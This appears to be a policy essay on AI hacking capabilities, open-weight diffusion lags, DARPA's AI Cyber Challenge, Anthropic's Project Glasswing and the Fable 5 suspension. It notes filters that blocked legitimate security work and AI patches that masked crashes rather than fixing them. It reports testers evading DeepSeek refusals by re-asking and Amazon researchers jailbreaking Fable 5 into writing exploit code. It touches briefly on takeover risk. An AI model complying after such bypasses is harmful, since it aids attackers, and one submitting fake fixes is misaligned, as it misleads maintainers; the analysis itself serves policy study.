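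How far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags depends on the test. It was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but in the 32-step attack it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which wasn't at the frontier even then. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, complains that a single number hides which capabilities the open models have matched. Z.ai claims in its *GLM-5.3* model card that the model leads on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, though Epoch's index puts it half a year behind in hacking overall. A defender worried mainly about newly discovered flaws may have much less time to prepare than the average suggests.

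It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so its estimate fell. But Epoch's general estimate rose by a month, and its cyber estimate is at the top of AISI's range. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. Epoch's October estimate implies that GLM-5.3, released in August, performed like the closed models of about January or February. By that measure, open models still had not matched the April capabilities half a year later.

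None of the hacking results applies to biology, and AISI says so about its own. If Toner was right that the buffer for known pathogens had begun by early 2025, it had lasted more than a year and a half by the time of Epoch's October estimate. If open models lag by the lengths in the table, the buffer could already have ended, but nobody has shown whether they have reached the capability that started it.

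When a buffer ends, attacks can become cheaper as well as more widely available. The simulated attack cost about $85 to run on the closed Claude Opus 4.5, but an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The testers got around the DeepSeek model's occasional refusals by asking again. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A patch protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where to look.

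### The arithmetic of delay

The buffer is the sum of three periods: the warning before a closed model has the capability, the diffusion lag, and any extra delay before someone publishes an open model. If a defense takes longer than that to build, people are exposed until it is ready.

Suppose forecasters give six months of warning and open models lag restricted ones by five months. The buffer is then 11 months, so a defense that takes 18 months would be ready seven months too late.

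| Illustrative case | Warning | Lag | Extra delay | Buffer | Exposure before an 18-month defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work begins at the forecast | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| Work begins when the closed model appears | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Open release waits two weeks | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Open release waits seven months | 6 | 5 | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| Forecast comes seven months earlier | 13 | 5 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

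Times in the table are in months. An extra month of warning is worth the same as a month's delay in release, but only if the warning leads someone to start work. A legislature that spends six months arguing over the budget uses up all of the original warning. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from four to eight months. Replacing the five-month lag with four months gives an exposure of eight months, and replacing it with eight gives four.

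Each month of delay removes one month of exposure, but its value depends on how far away the defense is. Suppose that there is a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack in each unprotected month. The chance of at least one attack in *m* such months is

1 − 0.98ᵐ

Over seven months, the chance of an attack is about 13.2%, and one month of delay reduces it by 1.8 percentage points. If the defense takes ten years, the exposure is 109 months, the chance of an attack is about 89%, and a month of delay reduces it by only 0.2 points. Delay helps most when a defense is nearly ready. If it is years away, a month of delay prevents little unless someone also speeds up the defense, and users still lose a month of an open model's benefits.

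This conclusion assumes that the first catastrophe is decisive. If attacks would keep happening and each would do similar damage, every month of delay would prevent the same expected harm, no matter how far off the defense was. A restrictionist who expects many moderate attacks therefore has a better case for a long delay than one who fears a single disaster and has no defense in progress.

### Keeping weights closed until the defenses exist

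Some restrictionists want the delay to last until defenses are ready, so that nobody publishes the weights of a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons before society can withstand such attacks. The ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose on open-weight models with expert virology skills could serve this purpose. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, has argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, answers that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

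A rough calculation shows the stakes in biology, though its inputs are guesses. Covid killed roughly 30 million people, counting deaths that official figures missed. If an open model that helps amateurs make pathogens raised the annual chance of a pandemic that deadly by a third of a percentage point, the expected toll would be 30 million ÷ 300, or 100,000 deaths a year. These deaths would be concentrated in rare years that each had millions. If each death counts as a loss of $1 million to $10 million, open release would have to produce $100 billion to $1 trillion a year in benefits that a closed release would not, just to offset the expected deaths.

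The calculation assumes that the safeguards on closed models hold, that some reasonably competent terrorists would use an open one, and that biological defenses stay as they are. If the increase in risk were a tenth as large, the toll would fall to 10,000. Better screening of DNA orders could remove much of the danger from amateurs, so the restriction need not be permanent.

Someone could accept all these numbers and still not campaign against releasing open weights. If AI takeover is the larger danger, open weights may help by letting researchers outside the big companies study and modify capable models, and by showing the public what AI can do. A campaign would also make enemies of people whose support the campaigners might need later. This argument weakens as models improve, because an open model that could greatly accelerate AI research or design new pathogens would add to the larger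 dangers.

The demand to wait for defenses has two practical weaknesses. First, a defense rarely has a clear finish date, so someone has to decide what counts as enough. If the standard is a vaccine that will take many years, the temporary rule becomes the open-ended control of a fixed capability that Toner opposes. Second, companies that sell closed models would benefit from a rule that kept out free competitors, so they would have little commercial reason to speed up the defenses that would end it. A rule with an expiry date, combined with funding for the defense, would put more pressure on governments to finish the work.

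A buffer's other weakness is that it ends with the first capable open release, whoever publishes it. If one laboratory waits seven months and a rival publishes an equivalent model on schedule, the delay adds nothing. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes a version of this argument against an American ban, since most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. He wants Washington to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. Part of the money would in effect pay for defense, because he hopes the models will lack dangerous skills and have guardrails that users can't easily remove. But he also suggests that closed laboratories sell rivals the right to train on their models' outputs, which could shorten the buffer unless the safety standards kept dangerous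 skills from transferring.

Chinese developers can also choose to delay releasing a model's weights. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai ran an evaluation with vetted security partners during that time and then published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register for their strongest hacking models and have set no date for ending the requirement. Two weeks is enough time to warn some software makers and fix particular flaws, but it would hardly help a water company that needs a year to replace its equipment.

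### Very fast progress and takeover

Toner acknowledges that her strategy might not work. She writes that she wouldn't like society's chances if several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, alongside economic upheaval, international conflict and the possibility of losing control of superintelligent AI. Even for a single threat, the buffer could be too short if infrastructure operators were very slow to change.

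She also worries that new techniques could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is close to an example of this. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and *GLM-5.3* attributes every improvement to further training. The company reports that the new model more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting flaws and that these skills "developed faster than we expected". If a model can surprise its own developer, forecasters may not provide the six months of warning in the example. Other groups with enough skill and computing power might also improve a published model themselves.

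Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument. Societies have long experience with technologies that give criminals more power, and adaptation buffers are a version of how they usually cope. She is much less confident that adaptation would work for machines more capable than people, which nobody has dealt with before. Her argument also leaves aside policies aimed at the frontier. For example, she doubts that security features built into chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might help to verify agreements between the United States and China.

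Toner suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation worry about takeover at least as much as about terrorists, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. When she presses them, they often expect progress to be so fast that the controls would matter only briefly. They want open releases delayed by a year or two, American models protected from Chinese theft, and time to prepare defenses, which is close to what Toner wants.

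## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: public prizes for open-source bug repair

Toner wanted defenders to use an adaptation buffer to build the best available AI into their software. The US government had begun something similar in 2023, two years before she wrote. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. The targets were open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, change and reuse. Banks, hospitals and utilities depend on such programs, and many of the people who maintain them are volunteers. ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, joined as a partner.

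### Planting flaws and scoring repairs

The organizers copied real open-source projects and inserted flaws into the copies. DARPA (2025) promised to keep the altered code out of the public versions. Forty-two teams entered. In the August 2024 semifinal, their systems worked on copies of five projects, including the Linux kernel and the SQLite database. The seven best teams each received $2 million and a year to improve their systems.

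The final had 63 planted flaws across 48 scored challenges, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed analysis of the contest. Some of these researchers belonged to the winning team, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized the final. The competing systems had to search a whole program in 16 challenges and were directed to a recent change in the code in the other 32. The organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on ones that developers had already fixed, so that a language model could not just recall the repair from its training data. Eight of the challenges had no planted flaw and tested whether the systems could find real ones.

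A typical system began with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. A language model read the code and wrote scripts that produced inputs in the right format, such as valid PDF files. After a crash, the system used the error report to trace the cause, and the model drafted a patch. The system rebuilt the program, reran the input that had caused the crash, and usually ran the project's own tests to check that the patch had not broken anything else. If a step failed, the model tried again.

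Teams earned up to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw and up to 6 for a working patch, because a patch saves a developer more work. Both values fell by half over the time allowed, so proving and patching a flaw earned 8 points at the start and 4 at the deadline. Teams could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether another tool's warning was genuine. They could earn up to 7 points for correctly linking all the evidence about one flaw, and lose as many for a wrong link.

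The organizers reduced a team's score on a challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. If *r* is the share that were correct, the reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit the multiplier

1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team loses almost nothing at *r* = 0.9, about 6% at 0.5, about 13% at 0.4, and about 41% at 0.2. A system could therefore submit some guesses with little penalty, but not a large number of them, which is roughly what a maintainer who has to read every report would want.

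The top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA (2024) put the total at $29.5 million, including the semifinal prizes and earlier awards to small businesses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 per team. Microsoft contributed cloud credits for the semifinal. Google also helped design the challenges and built a trial system to test them (Google, 2024).

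### What the systems found

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports much better results in the final than in the semifinal.

| | Semifinal (2024) | Final (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
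| Real flaws found, by DARPA's first count | 1 | 18 |

DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws in the final, not 63, so some early reports give lower percentages. The teams patched 68% of all 63 flaws and about 80% of those they found. The two rounds used different flaws. The final also let a team score for patching a flaw it had not proved, so some of the improvement between rounds may come from the rules.

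These totals combine the results of seven systems. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with 393 points, but its system failed without warning on every challenge built from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with 219 points, and Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, came third with 211. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the winner's lead to reliability. The second- and third-place systems gained few points after the middle of the 143-hour run, probably because one very large program had filled their disks.

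DARPA said that the teams spent about $152 per task, and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outside researchers, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, program manager Andrew Carney defined the $152 as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, including a correct verdict on a warning. He put total spending on computing and models at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. Even if all seven teams had proved, patched and linked every planted flaw and judged every warning, they would have had only 1,414 successes, so the count probably includes repeats. One finalist submitted more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw.

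Dividing the same $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. One efficient system would cost less, because this figure covers seven teams doing the same work in parallel. The figure also leaves out two years of engineers' time, so the full cost was higher. Costs varied a lot between teams. Trail of Bits (2025) calculated that Team Atlanta spent $103,300, or $263 per point, while Theori spent $31,800, or $151 per point.

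Counts of the real flaws vary by source and date. DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, 12 patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues before reporting them to maintainers, but some of these weren't security problems. The POI project, for example, warns users to expect errors of any type when it processes a document, so an input that merely causes an error there is not a vulnerability. Developers had already fixed some of the others, and OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had already found one.

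### What planted flaws measure

No one has a complete list of the flaws in real software, so someone who finds ten in a program can't tell whether that is most of them or one in a hundred. The organizers knew how many flaws they had planted, so 86% is a real detection rate, but only for the kinds of flaw they chose to plant.

Many of these flaws were easy to find and fix. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing without a language model on the same programs and found 34 of the 63. They then gave proof of each flaw to a minimal patching agent, which correctly patched 31, and to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, which correctly patched 33. Some planted backdoors carried a label containing the word "flag", and the repair was to delete them. Language models helped more with Java, where fuzzing alone found only 4 of 23 flaws because the inputs have to follow complicated rules.

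The contest also gave the systems help they would often lack elsewhere. Of the 22 flaws they found that ordinary fuzzing missed, 15 were in challenges that pointed to a recent code change. Every scored challenge came with a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test, and the organizers dropped five challenges that had none. Many real projects have no harness, or one that reaches only part of the code.

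Patches are harder to judge than crashes. When two experts read the patches that had passed every automated check, they rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the minimal agent's. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. Another stopped a crash in an image library but gave the picture the wrong colors at its edges. The two top finalists did better, but 16 to 21% of their patches were still wrong. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes a later review of 630 AI-written patches in which 20 to 40% passed the automated checks but were wrong. A maintainer still has to read each patch, and most projects are short of maintainer time.

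### Keeping the tools alive

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems under an open-source license, and all seven did. More than half a year after the final, however, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each team had written its system for the contest's cloud setup, which no longer existed. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Four teams had since published simpler versions or instructions for running their systems locally, but combining one team's fuzzer with another's patcher still required rewriting one of them.

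Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, built a common framework, also called OSS-CRS, that runs the systems on a user's own machine and stops them when they reach a spending limit. After moving Atlantis to it, they found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took over hosting the framework. It also hosts FuzzingBrain, the fourth-place team's system, which has found 62 flaws in 26 projects since the contest. According to Woeste, maintainers have confirmed 43 of these and fixed 36.

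DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and DARPA had paid $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These results are better evidence that the systems work on ordinary code than the results on planted flaws, although nobody knows how many flaws the systems missed.

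Theori now sells its system, while Trail of Bits works mostly on open-source projects and has a partnership with the US health department to look for flaws in medical devices. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to sign up, and Theori has agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators think their own staff are good enough, and others want the help but can't get permission.

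Finding flaws faster than people can fix them also creates work for maintainers. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Even a program with paid engineers has a backlog. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reported that a joint effort by OpenAI and Trail of Bits had produced 1,995 findings by late October and that maintainers had accepted 466 fixes.

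Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays developers under contract for planned maintenance of widely used open-source components, such as writing tests, replacing old code and improving how a project handles security reports. It grew out of a fund that the economy ministry set up in 2022. It has paid for work on curl and on Log4j, a Java logging library, and DARPA used both in its final.

Because it ran a prize contest, DARPA did not have to guess in advance which team had the right idea. It got seven working systems and a public record of where each one failed, which no maintenance contract would have produced. But the main prizes rewarded performance over six days, and no part of the score depended on whether anyone else could run the system a year later. A contract can pay someone to review patches and keep a tool working as cloud services and models change, although the agency has to choose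 whom to fund and may choose badly. The contest would have been more useful if DARPA had followed it with a few years of such contracts.

Cheaper repairs don't remove the need for public money either. If one of these systems cut the cost of the $200,000 library repair to $8,000, the repair would still cost more than any one firm stood to save.

### Who supports it, and who else can use it

Companies on both sides of the dispute over open models contributed to the challenge. Microsoft, which published the 2026 letter in favor of open weights, supplied credits and expert advice. Anthropic, whose chief executive wants mandatory tests before release, did the same. Anthropic's donation is the clearest support from the restrictionist side, but it does not amount to endorsing the policy. The companies also stood to gain, since about 94% of the finalists' model spending went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

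The program required very little of either side in the dispute. The tools are open, taxpayers funded the prizes, and the program placed no new restrictions on anyone's model. DARPA took no position on AI laws when it announced the results, so it did not present the contest as a substitute for them or a complement to them. Restrictionists can welcome the program as protection against models that escape control, and open-source advocates can welcome it as proof that publishing security tools helps defenders. Because neither side gives anything up, their support is weak evidence of how they would vote on a testing bill.

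Open-source advocates have reason to be dissatisfied, because the systems are open but mostly ran on closed models. Only one finalist used an open-weight model that it had trained further, and the free credits gave teams little reason to avoid closed models. A company that sells a closed model can raise its price or block security work, as Hugging Face's investigators found when their work was blocked in July 2026. Five of the seven teams used software that can route requests to different companies' models, so switching to an open-weight model should be possible, though the results might be worse.

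The contest was well timed. DARPA announced it in 2023, the teams published their systems in August 2025, and OSS-CRS appeared in March 2026, a month before Claude Mythos Preview showed a jump in hacking ability. A two-year contest started after that jump would have ended in 2028. Open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, so attackers would probably have had similar abilities for more than a year by then.

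The same tools can help attackers, who can skip the patching. For each flaw, the systems produce an input that triggers it, which is often the first step toward a working attack. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the finalists left 13 of the 25 real flaws unpatched. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but argue that the systems help defenders on balance because they repair flaws as well as find them. The organizers reported the real flaws to maintainers privately and kept the details secret until a fix was out or 90 days had passed.

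That argument is convincing for a project like curl, whose code is already public and whose developers can run the tools before each release. Publishing the tools probably gave skilled attackers little they lacked, since they already had fuzzers and language models. The argument is less convincing for the power and water systems that Hendrycks and colleagues consider hard to patch. Operators of critical infrastructure have also been slow to adopt the tools.

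## Claude Mythos Preview and early access for defenders

DARPA required its finalists to publish their bug-finding systems for anyone to use. Eight months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful tool that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic considered this general-purpose model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that such abilities would soon spread and that it did not yet have safeguards able to block the model's most dangerous outputs.

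In this case, the restriction and the defense depend on each other. Keeping the model private achieves little if nobody fixes vulnerabilities in the meantime, and the fixes help less if attackers get the model on the same day. However, no law required Anthropic to wait, and nothing stopped a rival from releasing an equivalent model.

### What the model could do

Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. According to Anthropic, the model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and thousands of other serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

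The best outside evidence is in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, built around industrial control systems. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, a month later, finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three.

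The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was watching for intruders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a way in, but AISI could not say how the model would perform against well-defended ones. Small hospitals, school districts and local utilities often have small, weakly defended systems.

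AISI has also had trouble estimating how quickly such abilities grow. In November 2025 it thought they were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend as well, and it was unclear whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

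### Who got in, and what the companies paid

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organizations at the same time. On 2 June it added about 150 more, based in over 15 countries.

OpenAI runs a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, but admits more people. Security workers who verify their identity can use versions of its models that refuse less. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, starting with a variant of GPT-5.4 trained to permit more security work. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* quotes the company as saying it did not think it "practical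 or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A wider program reaches more defenders, but it depends on checks to keep out criminals who claim to be security workers.

The two approaches have since moved closer together. In May OpenAI offered its next specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only as a limited preview. In October Anthropic opened a program that security professionals can apply to, with three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into one of those levels.

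| Company | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $100 million | Credits for using Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4 million | Donations to open-source security organizations |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | $35 million | Credits for securing open-source projects |
| OpenAI | $10 million | Credits for security teams |

Almost all of this is credit for using the companies' own products. A credit costs the seller less than its face value, and it can lead users to become paying customers. Once the Glasswing credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge participants $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input to the model and $125 per million tokens of output.

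### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their software that they considered high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it broke down the results in its first update on the program.

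| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of many. The bigger problem was that maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, as the bottom of the table shows. The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent unchecked because the maintainers asked for them. The share was lower for flaws of all severities combined, with 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws on Anthropic's public dashboard. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, carried the dashboard's figures.

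In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason for the secrecy, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. It explained the low number of patches by saying that projects normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and that many are overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

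More time would help if either of the first two explanations is right, but not if the third is. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. If that average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slowest cases, and 455 of the 530 repairs were unfinished. The joint effort by OpenAI and Trail of Bits had the same problem over a longer period, with maintainers having accepted fixes for only about 23% of its findings by late October.

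Organizations with paid engineers did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, generally available model. They patched so many mostly because they were repairing their own code. This suggests that a second engineer would help many open-source projects more than a stronger model.

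The spending did not match the problem. At $200,000 a year each, Anthropic's $4 million in donations would pay for 20 engineers for one year. Each would have to handle about 80 of the 1,596 reports on top of the project's ordinary work. The $35 million fund is better aimed because part of it pays for patching flaws in widely used projects and for automating repairs in ways others can copy. But it too consists of credits, and a person still has to check the patches a model writes.

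### How much the head start is worth

Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other developers would have models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 in April, but it was a closed model with safeguards. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models still trailed the April generation in mid-October. Defenders therefore had a lead of at least six months over attackers who rely on open models.

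Installing patches also takes time. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches, which predates these models, found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws already being exploited. Mass exploitation of the listed flaws typically showed up within five days. If maintainers need two weeks to write a patch and half of users need another 55 days to install it, a flaw must reach the maintainers 69 days before attackers can find it. For a deadline of 2 December, maintainers would need to know about the flaw by 24 September. Half of users would still be exposed on 2 December, and the estimate is probably optimistic because people tend to install patches faster for flaws already under attack.

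A head start can also make things worse for slow organizations, because attackers can work backward from published patches to the flaws they fix, as the Firefox tests with GLM-5.3 showed. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times as many patches as usual. A company that installs them within days benefits, but a hospital that can't restart its equipment until the next maintenance period faces more risk.

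Anthropic admitted that its first group included few organizations in power, water and healthcare. The second group covered all three, but the announcement named no members and did not mention schools. Anthropic looked for organizations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because repairing one supplier's product protects every customer who installs the update. The approach does less for a town water company that runs old equipment whose manufacturer has closed, or for a school whose main weakness is a shared password.

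About 200 organizations had access in June, at most 0.2% of the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thinks will probably need the most advanced tools.

In August Anthropic found a better way to reach the remaining defenders. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), security companies would build Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into products that hospitals and utilities already use. Users would receive a suggested patch or an alert but could not give the model instructions, which makes it hard to misuse. The approach should work well for an organization that already buys such products and has someone to act on the alerts, but it offers little to one that has neither. AISI advised everyone to install updates regularly, control who can log in, and keep thorough records of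 activity, all of which require staff more than advanced AI.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, before the repairs were finished and less than three weeks after it had reported 75 patches. It had made general release depend on better safeguards on the model. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with filters that pass most questions about hacking or biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Defenders keep their head start if the filters work, but the US government soon decided that they might not.

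### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

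The concern came from Amazon, one of the Glasswing launch partners. Its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used it to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two sides give very different accounts of how serious this was.

Officials claimed in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking ability. A senior official also accused Anthropic of dismissing the government's first calls. People close to the company denied this and said the government had asked it to withdraw the model within 90 minutes without giving details.

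Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special, because every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and said she had seen Amazon's findings, also described the prompts as defensive work. Their account is the more convincing one, because the government published no technical evidence against it and withdrew the order within three weeks. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and officials reasonably worried that hostile states could get past the filters.

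On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result an uneasy truce.

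Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. The American organizations approved on 26 June regained it after two weeks. Glasswing members abroad waited longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating over their access on 30 June. The rule was meant to keep a hacking tool from foreign adversaries, but it also cut off foreign companies that were using the tool to repair their software.

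### The security professionals' letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The letter appeared on 14 June, two days after the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included Abhishek Arya, who founded Google's OSS-Fuzz service, and J. Michael Daniel, the head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, where security companies share information about attacks.

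The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* argued that any model must be able to recognize insecure code in order to write secure code. It said that officials who treat this ability as an offensive weapon leave developers without it, while Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. The letter asked the government to lift the order. It also asked that any future rules be based on scientific tests, made through a democratic process, and applied only as far as safety requires, with time for companies to fix problems.

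The signatories' argument partly works against them, because they said that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws and that many of them used other models every day. If so, losing two models for a few weeks did defenders little harm, and the head start gave them little advantage. AISI's results suggest that Mythos Preview was clearly better at long attacks but that other models could do much of the routine work. The letter's strongest point is the narrower one that the behavior Amazon reported was routine.

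They acknowledged that some of them doubted whether regulating AI was the right approach at all. Anthropic supported regulation and had argued that the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but it objected that this order followed no clear or fair process. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls on this occasion but said that the administration's stumbles on AI policy over two years illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

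### Saxe's case for wide release

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, published on 1 July, the AI and cybersecurity specialist Joshua Saxe (2026) argued more generally that limits on AI models' hacking ability make society less safe, because safety depends on who adopts the ability and how fast. He argued that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can test it before release. They also have more to gain from AI, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization by older methods.

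He added that serious attackers avoid closed models, where the company can watch and ban them, and turn to open ones, whose safety training they can remove. Limits on closed models would then mainly restrict defenders. He wanted American companies to offer their best security abilities widely in closed models, with monitoring, and to publish stronger open-weight models too. He accepted that this would help some attackers, but thought it much riskier to have Chinese models running commands on the servers of democratic countries.

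Glasswing's results support part of this. The 2,100 repairs by ordinary business customers show that wide access to a decent model can do a lot of good, and the filters on Fable 5 blocked legitimate work. Saxe is also right that much of the danger comes from neglected basics, such as exposed administrator pages, missing login checks and outdated software.

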